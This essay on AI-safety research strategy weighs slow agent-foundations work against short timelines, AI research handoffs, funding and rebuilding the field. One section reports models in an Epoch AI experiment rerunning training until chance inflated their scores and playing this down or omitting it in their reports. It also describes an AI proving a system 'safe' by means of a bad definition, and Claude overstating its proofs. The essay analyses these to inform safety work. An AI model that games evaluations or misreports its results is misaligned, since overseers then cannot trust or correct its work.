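Someone can think slow research will probably be too late and still prefer it to near-term work. The post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers a researcher who expects catastrophe soon and is convinced that no near-term approach can make it less likely. For this researcher, quick projects are useless, so even a small chance of completing a slow one in time is better. The same reasoning supports recruiting researchers and building up the field.

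The argument is valid, but its author does not believe the premise. A reader replied that nobody could justify such confidence in it, because people had tried so few near-term approaches. Researchers have since tried more, including the steering vectors that revealed misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These methods have important limits but are not useless.

A less extreme premise is enough. With a median timeline of five years, slow research is the better bet if a successful quick project is worth less than a third as much as a successful slow one. A pessimist about near-term technical work may easily believe that.

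The argument favours slow research only for someone who has given up on quick policy work as well as quick technical work. MIRI's leaders come close to giving up on quick technical work, but their choice of advocacy is consistent because advocacy is also a near-term approach.

### Does fast feedback help on every timeline?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects regular feedback to speed up research however far off AGI is, and compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". In the simple model, if better feedback shortens the lag from ten years to seven, the chance of finishing in time rises from 25% to 38% with a five-year median, and from 71% to 78% with a twenty-year median. Feedback helps in both cases, but more when time is short.

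This supports adding checks to a slow programme, as ARC does with its tests on small networks, rather than replacing it with a quick one. DeepMind accepts that its advice would feel less urgent to someone confident in very long timelines.

Feedback can also change the goal of the research. In the discussion of DeepMind's essay, Richard, the reader who had defended curiosity-driven science, argued that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field later put that aim on hold to improve results that were easier to measure. AI has progressed extremely fast since then, but researchers still cannot explain how the resulting systems work. This history fits both DeepMind's claim that feedback speeds up progress and Richard's worry that the progress will be towards whatever people measure. Richard admitted that it was easy to fit such a story to events afterwards.

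### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

DeepMind gives extra weight to short timelines because it thinks those are the most important futures to influence. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, examines this common view. It defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The note compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

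For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, Forethought calculates

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

People who favour focusing on short timelines usually consider only how much one person can reduce the risk of AI takeover. One person may be able to reduce it more if timelines are short, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2027 and the risk is probably higher. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for another reason, such as a small group seizing power.

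Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the second term separately. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation. On a scale where 1 is the best case, Mia got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and Will got 0.044 and 0.068. The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by Mia's estimate, and 54% more by Will's. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would then do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

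Both also valued 2035 above 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence if AI took longer. (Mia's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 Forethought gives, but the order stays the same.) Their main worry about 2027 was that a sudden advance would concentrate power among very few people.

Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage on shorter timelines. Funders have more leverage on timelines closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well until new organisations and researchers are ready. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more, because society is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

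These numbers are very uncertain. For the 2027 scenario, Mia put the chance of giving power to people with good enough values at 57%, and Will put it at 16%. Forethought warns that its contributors could easily have ranked short timelines highest on another day, and it considers the reasoning more important than the figures.

Leverage also has to be weighed against probability. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is three times as likely as the 2035 one should still prepare mainly for 2027, even if success in 2035 is worth 1.5 times as much. Forethought doesn't estimate the value of slow alignment research in particular, but it does say that strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable on longer timelines, and that postponing them sometimes has a downside.

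Its point about neglect can also favour slow research. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people were working on iterative alignment in 2025, while several theoretical agendas had at most ten. If each doubling of a group's size adds the same amount of progress, and the two subjects are equally important, one more person in a group of ten adds nearly fifty times as much as one more in a group of 500. That would outweigh the slow agenda's disadvantage with a two-year median, but not with a one-year median. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, and some agendas may be small because few people find them promising.

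Slow research needs to start now even if the field will be much larger later. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. If this continues, the community will have between 2.4 and 7.5 times its present resources in nine years. It could then run many more projects in parallel, but that would not make up for lost time on research whose steps must be done in sequence. Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a similar distinction in 2014, arguing that some work to reduce existential risk is worth more when done early and some when done late. Choosing a direction, training people and starting work with many successive steps are best done early. Work on the details of a threat is often better left until people can see the threat clearly. A funder who takes Forethought's advice and plans for 2035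 has about nine years, so a theoretical programme with an eight-year lag would have to begin almost immediately.

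## Could AI systems finish the research that people drop?

AI systems could probably finish some of it, especially proofs of precisely stated theorems. In 2026 they were much worse at judging results and noticing that an approach had failed. A handoff is therefore most likely to work in a programme whose human researchers have already worked out what to prove. This is a reason to keep some people on slow theory even if AI will take over before they finish.

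### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a programme with decades of work left when AGI arrives can still be valuable, because AI systems could continue it. A simple comparison of payoff lags with timelines would count such a programme as worthless, because it assumes that AI gives no help with the research. Once AI systems can do research, somebody will have to choose what they work on, and people can direct them well only towards subjects that people already partly understand. An unfinished agenda gives the AI something definite to continue. Without one, people would have to rely much more on the AI's judgement about what is worth pursuing.

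The argument holds even on short timelines, because someone who is sure that AI systems will be able to do research in three years can still value three years of progress on a thirty-year programme. Nesov thought the argument applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because research on controlling AI systems or interpreting language models may be useful soon anyway.

One reader saw the same pattern in research on ageing. Scientists who study slow biological changes need records that take decades to collect, and a clever AI that arrives in 2030 cannot go back and collect them. The comparison suggests that early human work is most valuable when AI will not be able to do it much faster, a condition Nesov did not state.

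### A model of the handoff

Suppose an agenda needs four years of framing (finding the right questions and definitions) and then eight years of formal work (proving things about them), and AI systems that can do the research arrive at the end of the fourth year. If people kept working until then, only the formal work is left, but if they dropped the agenda at the beginning, the AI has all twelve years of work to do.

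A hypothetical project would take people 12 years, with four spent framing the problem and eight on the formal work. If AI does everything ten times as fast as people, it would finish the project from scratch in 12 / 10 = 1.2 years, or in 8 / 10 = 0.8 years if people had already framed the problem. Those four years of human work would save less than five months. But if AI speeds up only the formal work, starting from scratch would take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 years, and having the framing already done would save four years.

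| How much AI speeds up the work | Cold start | Framing already done | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything twofold | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Everything tenfold | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| Framing twofold, formal work tenfold | 2.8 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| Only formal work, tenfold | 4.8 years | 0.8 years | 4 years |

In every case

time saved = years of framing done / AI's speed-up at framing

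Getting better at proving theorems does not make AI's need for human framing any smaller. The formal work remains to be done whether or not people have framed the problem, so framing it saves the same amount of work however fast AI can do the proofs.

Saving time matters only if there is a deadline. If AI speeds up all the work tenfold, early framing determines whether the research is finished in time only when developers need the results between 0.8 and 1.2 years after AI researchers arrive. With more time, the AI would finish without early framing, and with less, it would be late even with it. If AI speeds up only the formal work, the range is 0.8 to 4.8 years.

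If the window is equally likely to have any length up to five years, those ranges give early work an 8% chance of being decisive when AI can do the framing and an 80% chance when it cannot. If the window is at most two years, the chances are 20% and 60%. So early work matters most when AI cannot do the framing. If AI can do it, early work matters mainly when the window is short but still long enough for the formal work.

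### Would anyone put AI to work on it?

Nikola Jurkovic agreed that a handoff was possible. But in his reply to Nesov, he argued that AI agents will pursue a research direction only if the leaders of AI companies choose it or defer to agents that choose it. He thought that if the leaders did not respect a long-term agenda, the work done on it would probably be wasted. He therefore recommended that researchers try to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, put themselves in a position to supervise AI agents, and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort.

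John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. No company had a lasting lead, and companies sold access to models nearly as good as the best. Researchers outside the companies could use those models on whatever they liked, so learning to work productively with AI mattered more for them than persuading executives.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies do have an advantage in computing power. Once AI can automate research, he expected them to keep more of that power for their own projects than they sold to the public. He added that finishing alignment research sooner would not help if dangerous AI arrived sooner still, so the theorists would have to persuade the companies after all. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and only one of them would need to sell access. He also doubted that computing power would limit alignment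 research much.

Thane Ruthenis gave reasons why even that one company might stop selling. Its best model might be too useful to hackers, or more profitable to use than to rent out. If progress became very fast, a 90-day delay in public access could also leave outsiders as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Wentworth's position has held up fairly well for mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000 at the public prices of an earlier model. At $2,000 each, the $144,000 that Abram Demski wanted for a year of research would pay for 72 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Even if nine attempts in ten fail, $144,000 would still pay for about seven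 solutions.

But OpenAI used an internal version of a model it had not yet released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes policy researcher Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. Such a gap would hurt ambitious interpretability more than agent foundations, because the readable networks that Leo Gao's team builds need far more computation than ordinary ones, while a theorist may need to spend only a few thousand dollars on proofs.

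### A tenfold loss, and the danger of bad theory

Charbel-Raphaël, another reader, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better for a future AI than nothing, but he thought short timelines made slow research about a tenth as useful. His figure was a guess, but it matches the row of the model in which AI does the framing ten times as fast as people. In that case, each year of human framing saves only a tenth of a year of AI work.

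His main objection was that, with only a few years left, researchers who work on deep theory give up time they could spend monitoring current systems, studying their internals or improving policy. This is a strong objection because a handoff depends on such work. Nobody should hand alignment research to an AI that people cannot monitor, so a funder who pays for theory in the hope of a handoff also needs somebody to succeed at near-term safety.

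He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in theory would welcome an argument that it still matters. That is a reason to examine the argument's assumptions more closely, but it does not show that any of them is false.

Charbel-Raphaël's remaining worry was that current theory might be wrong, and that giving it to an AI would entrench the mistake. The model can show how serious this is. Suppose the AI accepts a flawed framing, spends 0.8 years on the formal work, and only then discovers that it must start again from nothing. If AI speeds up everything tenfold, the whole process takes 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 years, compared with 1.2 years for a cold start. Using the human framing then saves time on average only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right:

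0.8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.2

If AI speeds up only the formal work, trying a flawed human framing first takes 0.8 + 4.8 = 5.6 years, against 4.8 for starting from scratch. The human framing is therefore worth trying if it has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. So doubts about agent foundations are a good reason to ignore it if AI can produce a better theory by itself, but a much weaker reason if AI can't. People can further reduce the danger of a bad framing by including tests that would expose it early, and by handing over several framings with a record of what is wrong with each.

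### AI as a mathematician

AI is now extremely good at formal work and has solved hundreds of open problems. For example, an OpenAI system disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had failed for decades to settle some of these problems, so the tenfold speed-up in the model seems low for proofs.

Demski has tried using AI for agent foundations itself. In 2026 he spent about two months working with Anson Berns and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. They represented both the people and the AI as logical inductors, idealised reasoners whose beliefs about mathematics improve as they think for longer. They wanted to adapt existing results on when one reasoner should defer to another.

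Claude wrote many of the proofs and checked them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Demski thought the model had passed some kind of threshold, because he could keep making progress. But he was not confident that AI had made the work faster. He had spent a couple of weeks trying to understand the results for himself and expected to need at least a couple more to write a rough draft.

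This is one researcher's impression, and several more capable models have appeared since. It still shows that outsiders can already use AI to continue an agenda that its original employer dropped. But Demski chose the question, knew which earlier results to adapt, and could list what the set-up left out, such as self-fulfilling predictions. An AI starting without his help would have had to do all of that itself.

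### AI as an independent researcher

AI has done much worse when running a project alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' results as if reviewing for the conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

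The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like those the human authors had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded too quickly that the ideas were wrong, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither agent spent half of the $3,000. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

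Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. The experiment matters for Nesov's argument because it was a kind of handoff. People chose a good question and gave it to an AI, but that was not enough for the AI to do the research well.

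Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested a more complete handoff. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower speed. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

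The group then tested whether models could reproduce the result after seeing the paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read it during training, and in a separate test the group gave Fable 5 the full text. None of them matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.1 by partly rebuilding the published method, which Fable 5.1 tried to build but abandoned after several disappointing experiments. So even a finished paper did not guarantee that an AI could reproduce the work, let alone extend it.

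The result covers only one method, and Owen and Bye point out that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. It also comes from experimental research, where an agent has to get many practical details right at once. In mathematics, an agent can check each step before taking the next, which is probably one reason AI has done so much better there.

### How fast is this changing?

The best evidence on speed is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

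An assessment of one company's overall progress cannot show how much AI would speed up work on a theory of agency. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which resemble formal work more than framing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

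If a twofold speed-up applied equally to framing and proof, early work would keep half its value. In the model, the research would take six years from a cold start and four with the framing already done. The twofold figure describes the present, and the speed-up may soon be much larger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, extending a trend in Anthropic's internal data, expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

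Faster progress also leaves AI less time to finish the research before superintelligence arrives. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If developers reach superintelligence only six months after AI can take over a theoretical programme, the model's 0.8 years of formal work would take too long, even if people had already done all the framing. People would also need to have started some of the proofs, or AI would have to be considerably more than ten times as fast as people at them.

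In his reply to Nesov, David Manheim argued that the window could be much longer, because superintelligence might take a long time even if an early form of AGI arrives soon. He also argued that a way to align the early systems might not work on later ones. In that case, slow theoretical work would have time to finish, and the problem of aligning the later systems would still be unsolved.

### Which fields will AI take over first?

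A post from May 2026, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks ten areas of AI safety. Its author, who was moving into the field, scored each area out of five on how easily people can check its results and on how much AI companies would gain by automating it. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, came first, with three for ease of checking and five for companies' gain. Interpretability came second, with five and four, and agent foundations came last, with one on each.

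The author called the ranking rough and based it on judgement rather than experiments. It still supports Jurkovic's concern, because a company that gains little from agent foundations has little reason to use its best models on it. It also suggests that ambitious interpretability would lose less from a pause than agent foundations would. An AI that proposes an explanation of a network can test it by changing the network and seeing what happens, so it can try many explanations without waiting for a person. However, the author expected new interpretability methods to need some human insight.

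Agent foundations' score of one point for checking results seems too low for some of its work and about right for the rest. A computer can check a proof about agents as easily as any other proof, but it can't check whether the theorem is about the right thing. AI might therefore take over most of the subject's formal work early and its framing very late, and human framing is most valuable in that case.

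Readers disagreed about whether the order mattered. One thought that models already had the technical knowledge for every field and lacked only a general ability to explore, so all the fields would be automated at about the same time. If so, early framing will lose most of its value quite suddenly. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found give this view some support, because poor judgement and a reluctance to start again would hurt research in any field. Another reader thought the hardest parts of alignment to automate were also the most important, with complete reverse engineering of networks as a possible exception.

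*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* raises another concern, close to Teixeira's. It forecasts that most research on making AI more capable will become ten times faster before safety research does, because it has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new ideas. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take it lightly. It proposes, among other remedies, that safety researchers prepare benchmarks and research proposals now so that AI has something to work on. This is close to Nesov's advice, though the author is more concerned with experiments than with theory.

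### What a proof checker cannot check

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. That is enough to verify a result on the unit distance conjecture, because everyone agrees on what a point and a distance are. But much of the work in agent foundations is choosing the definitions, and a proof checker can't judge whether they are the right ones.

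Suppose theorists call an AI system safe if it never does anything its overseer has forbidden. An AI doing alignment research designs a system and proves that it is safe in this sense, and Lean accepts the proof. The system could still cause a disaster by persuading its overseer to forbid nothing. The proof is correct, but the definition doesn't describe what people wanted.

Assumptions can cause the same problem. An AI that can't prove a design safe may be able to do so by assuming that the overseer notices every harmful plan, which is most of what people hoped to establish. It may even add assumptions that contradict each other. As in the example of the five- and ten-dollar bills, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a theorem with contradictory assumptions can pass the checker even though it applies to nothing.

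Demski ran into a simpler version of the problem. Several times he found a large gap between what Claude said it had proved and what Lean had verified. Even when the two agree, he has to decide whether the written explanation matches the idea he had in mind, and whether that idea describes the real world. He also observed that an impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought carefully. Such a model is much weaker evidence now that AI can produce one on request.

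Fast AI proofs can still help with framing. A theorist who proposes a definition can ask an AI what follows from it, and may learn within a day that it has absurd consequences, which might have taken months without AI. If this makes framing twice as fast, a cold start in the model takes 2.8 years instead of 4.8, so early human work saves two years instead of four. Proofs help more when a question is already close to being mathematical. Researchers who discussed this in 2026 thought that explaining a neural network might be close enough, while some questions about values were still too vague for proofs to be useful.

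### Can people trust the AI that does the work?

In Epoch AI's experiment, both models, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention them.

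Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The researchers could correct the scores because the task had a numerical result and they could read the models' reasoning. A misleading definition of safety would be harder to catch because it produces no score to recalculate.

People can gain confidence in research by checking the result or by having good reason to trust whoever produced it. When a result is hard to check, they must rely more on trust, and a field that studies how to make AI trustworthy can't assume that the AI systems doing its research already are. Some of Nesov's critics thought this ruined his argument. Kabir Kumar objected that Nesov was assuming an AI could be powerful enough to do the research without having much agency of its own. Another reader, who used the name Haiku, wrote that the AI would be misaligned and called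 the argument a way for researchers to feel better about what they were already doing.

If Haiku is right about the AI, a handoff fails no matter how much framing people have done, and only a halt or human research can help. The objection is weaker if people can limit the damage an unreliable AI does, and a proof checker can limit some of it. Suppose an AI submits two hundred pages of proof that depend on three pages of definitions and assumptions. The checker would catch any false step in the proof, so people need to examine only the three pages. If people wrote those pages before the AI was available, they need only confirm that the AI has not changed them.

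Early framing may therefore be worth more than the time it saves the AI. Suppose AI does everything ten times as fast, but people need a year to understand and check any framing that an AI invents. Starting from scratch then takes 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 years, while starting from a framing that people already understand takes 0.8. Four years of human work would save 1.4 years instead of 0.4, so the work would lose about a factor of three in value, rather than the factor of ten that Charbel-Raphaël estimated. This holds only if some of the people who did the framing are still around, or if they wrote it down well enough for others to learn it in much less than a year.

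## Can an abandoned field be rebuilt?

A field can probably recover if a few of its original researchers keep working and have time to teach. Rebuilding one from its papers alone is likely to take longer, and nobody can tell beforehand how much longer. Agent foundations has so far been a test of the first, easier case. MIRI let its agent foundations team go in June 2024, but Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant carried on, Sam Eisenstat stayed at MIRI, and Vanessa Kosoy already had her own group. Since then the field has gained several small organisations, some new money and a supply of students. It is too early to tell whether the students will produce important research.

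### Money for the people who stayed

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two recommended grants for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a new organisation that trains people in agent foundations, one of $165,000 for technical research and one of $79,000 for algorithm design. Recommended grants in the same round included $593,000 for a research programme named after Eisenstat, $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell, $202,000 for the theorist James Payor and $140,000 for Kosoy's laboratory.

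Together these come to almost $1.7 million, about 5% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended that year. That is slightly more than the $1.6 million it recommended for MIRI. The total overstates funding for agent foundations, because it includes money for Wentworth and Lorell, who work on the neighbouring theory of natural abstractions. The fund also warns that some recommendations may never become grants.

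Most of this money was for people who were already doing theory. More than a third was for Eisenstat's programme, and MIRI was to receive half of his share, so it still hosted some of the research. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who had led MIRI's turn away from agent foundations, sat on the six-person panel that suggested $251,000 of Eisenstat's grant. The published figures do not show how either of them judged it. But MIRI's loss of hope in 2024 did not persuade every funder to stop.

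### Kosoy's two-person laboratory

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher at her Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), in addition to herself and Alex Appel. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from five sources, including MIRI and the British agency ARIA. At that rate, the $140,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund would last about four months.

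The new researcher would have worked on one of three problems. The first is how a learner can use the fact that the world is built from reusable parts. Suppose ten features of a situation can each be present or absent, which gives 1,024 combinations. A learner that treats every combination separately has to see them all. If each feature affects the outcome independently, a learner that discovers this has only about ten effects to learn. A theory of when such shortcuts work might explain why neural networks do well in situations that were not in their training data.

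Another problem is how an agent should reason about its own thinking, especially when one mistake could be irreversible. The last is how several agents can learn about each other. If two ordinary Bayesian learners meet, each one's hypotheses must include the other, whose hypotheses must in turn include the first. Kosoy hopes to avoid this circularity with infra-Bayesianism.

The request raised no money. This is weak evidence about the field's support, since the laboratory had five other sources of funding and large funders rarely look for projects on Manifund. The risks Kosoy listed are more informative. Two of the three were failing to find a suitable researcher and hiring one who turned out not to be skilled enough, so she was not sure she could find the right person even with the money.

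### A month in a Czech chateau

AFFINE is trying to train such people. In early 2026, its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* proposed a seminar for about 35 people at a chateau in the Czech countryside, at a cost of $179,520. AFFINE said it had raised nothing yet, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money seems to have gone to other work under the same name. In February a private donor agreed to pay for the seminar.

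Several established researchers supported the proposal because they thought other training programmes had stopped teaching the hardest parts of alignment. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, often got the sense that recent graduates of MATS had not heard even the basic case for why alignment might be difficult. If this continued, he was not sure the field would "even really remember what it was supposed to be about". This is one person's impression of the graduates he has met, but it describes how a field could lose its understanding of a problem without losing researchers.

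The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May. According to AFFINE, thirty people took part, and the mentors included Demski and Richard Ngo. If the organisers kept to their budget, the seminar cost about $6,000 per participant. AFFINE had told applicants, in *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, that they would spend the month learning and explaining ideas rather than trying to produce new research. Good mentors were scarce, so participants learned mostly from one another, using an app to list the topics they could teach.

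The organisers found it surprisingly hard to stop participants from trying to impress them. They had said they would not judge anyone by output, but the participants did not believe it and looked for whatever the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organisers called everyone together and told them to stop concentrating on presentable results. It finally helped to tell participants bluntly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could finish in a month. The organisers also decided they had scheduled too many activities and left too little time for people to think together at a whiteboard.

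A funder who offers long-term funding may still get hurried research, because people trained elsewhere bring their old habits with them. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, had predicted a related problem when AFFINE published its plan. His students tended to escape into studying linear algebra or reading other people's work. Linear algebra may be hard, but the next step is always clear, whereas an alignment researcher has to keep going when it isn't. Mayer thought AFFINE had no idea how to teach that skill. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, replied that it would try, but that he did not expect most participants to acquire it.

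A month later, the participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem. On average, they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. These scores show people liked the seminar and felt they had learned something. They do not measure research progress, and there was no comparison group. AFFINE could learn more by asking experts to grade explanations of an open problem that participants gave before and after the seminar, without telling the experts which were which. It could also count how many participants are still working on theory two years later.

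The organisers never expected the month-long seminar to be enough, and wanted to follow it with an eleven-month fellowship for about ten people, which would have brought the full cost to $1.6 million. The cost per fellow would have been roughly $144,000, almost exactly what Demski had asked for to support himself for a year. On the organisers' scale, the seminar alone would achieve 44% of the project's value, and adding a bare-bones fellowship for $60,000 more would raise this to 70%.

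Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, urged donors to pay for the fellowship too. He thought that learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years, and that much of what people gained in a month might go to waste without further support. After the seminar, AFFINE still hoped to start a fellowship. It had scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and was asking donors to pay its three organisers the minimum wage for two months.

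### Iliad and AIXI Labs

Much more teaching now happens at Iliad, which Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its organisers, describes as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. Iliad expected more than 100 researchers at its first conference in 2024 and again in 2025, and planned for 150 to 200 in August 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea* records two grants for the 2025 conference from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. They total $326,630, about four-fifths of what Kosoy's laboratory spent in a year.

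These conferences also cover subjects other than agent foundations, such as AI debate and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. Iliad holds a separate Agent Foundations conference too, and it planned for about 35 people at the third one, in March 2026. That number is probably a better guide to how many people work seriously on agent foundations.

Iliad has also begun training newcomers. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes a month-long, full-time course that runs every second month for students already strong in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. In the second half of 2026, Iliad (2026) added three groups of research fellows to the one it had already planned. The fellowships last 11 to 14 weeks and cover the fellows' costs.

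Iliad selects people by their estimated mathematical strength. Ngo, commenting on AFFINE's plans, said he cared much more about clarity of thinking than about technical skill. He also worried that AFFINE's preference for good team players might exclude some of the most interesting scientists. Nobody has followed enough students for long enough to show who is right. But clear thinking has probably become more important now that AI can write many of the proofs, since choosing what to prove depends more on it than on technique.

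Iliad gives short timelines as its reason for expanding, because people who join sooner have longer to contribute. Gietelink Oldenziel thought it plausible that the world was on track for superintelligence by Christmas 2026, but Iliad's December fellows don't finish until March 2027. Training them is a hedge in case superintelligence arrives later, though there would be little reason to do it if the earlier date were certain.

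AIXI Labs, which Wyeth and his colleagues announced in July 2026, is closer to the old style of agent foundations. Cole Wyeth founded it with a core team of three, including Marcus Hutter, who invented the mathematical model it takes its name from. AIXI is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that might be producing what it observes and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

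weight = 2^(−length in bits)

AIXI gives a 10-bit program 1,024 times the starting weight of a 20-bit one. It discards programs that conflict with its observations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across those that remain. No real computer could run it. AIXI Labs hopes to prove results about the dangers of AIXI and about safer variants, then test the conclusions on agents built from language models.

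A commenter objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI maximises reward, while developers use reward to signal what they want a model to do. They keep the training methods that convey this signal well and drop the others, so advanced systems may never resemble AIXI. The objection is serious because proofs about AIXI help only if real systems share the features the proofs rely on. AIXI Labs concedes that its claim about powerful agents converging towards AIXI needs more rigour. It also lists among its unanswered questions how an agent should reason about itself as part of the world, which is the subject of *Embedded Agency*.

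The laboratory has funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, among others, and is hiring at £120,000 to £160,000 a year. It may not continue to do slow theory, though, because the pressures that closed MIRI's programme are also affecting its successors. Wyeth has become convinced that timelines might be quite short, partly because his earlier view of what language models could not do led him to poor predictions. He is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards direct safety research, and the next group of fellows will do more experiments.

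### Too few teachers

Counting new organisations overstates the recovery, because the same people appear in several of them. AFFINE named Wyeth and his colleague Aram Ebtekar as mentors alongside Demski, and Garrabrant was due to attend Iliad's 2025 conference. Students are easier to add than teachers, so the supply of teachers limits how fast the field can grow.

Suppose each experienced theorist can train one successor every three years, and nobody leaves. A field with eight theorists then grows to sixteen in three years, while a field with two needs nine years to reach the same size (2, 4, 8, 16). Losing six of eight theorists therefore delays the field by six years, even if money is plentiful from then on. Peer teaching like AFFINE's might shorten the delay, but AFFINE's survey cannot show whether thirty people who teach one another learn what an experienced theorist would have taught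 them.

If no researchers remained, the first new theorists would have to teach themselves from the literature. Agent foundations has not had to be rebuilt this way, but other fields have come closer to it.

### The warhead material that nobody could make

In 2000 the US government began to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead that submarines carry. The warhead needed Fogbank, a classified material that US factories had last made in the 1980s. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of how Fogbank was made. Almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the production buildings, except for a small pilot plant.

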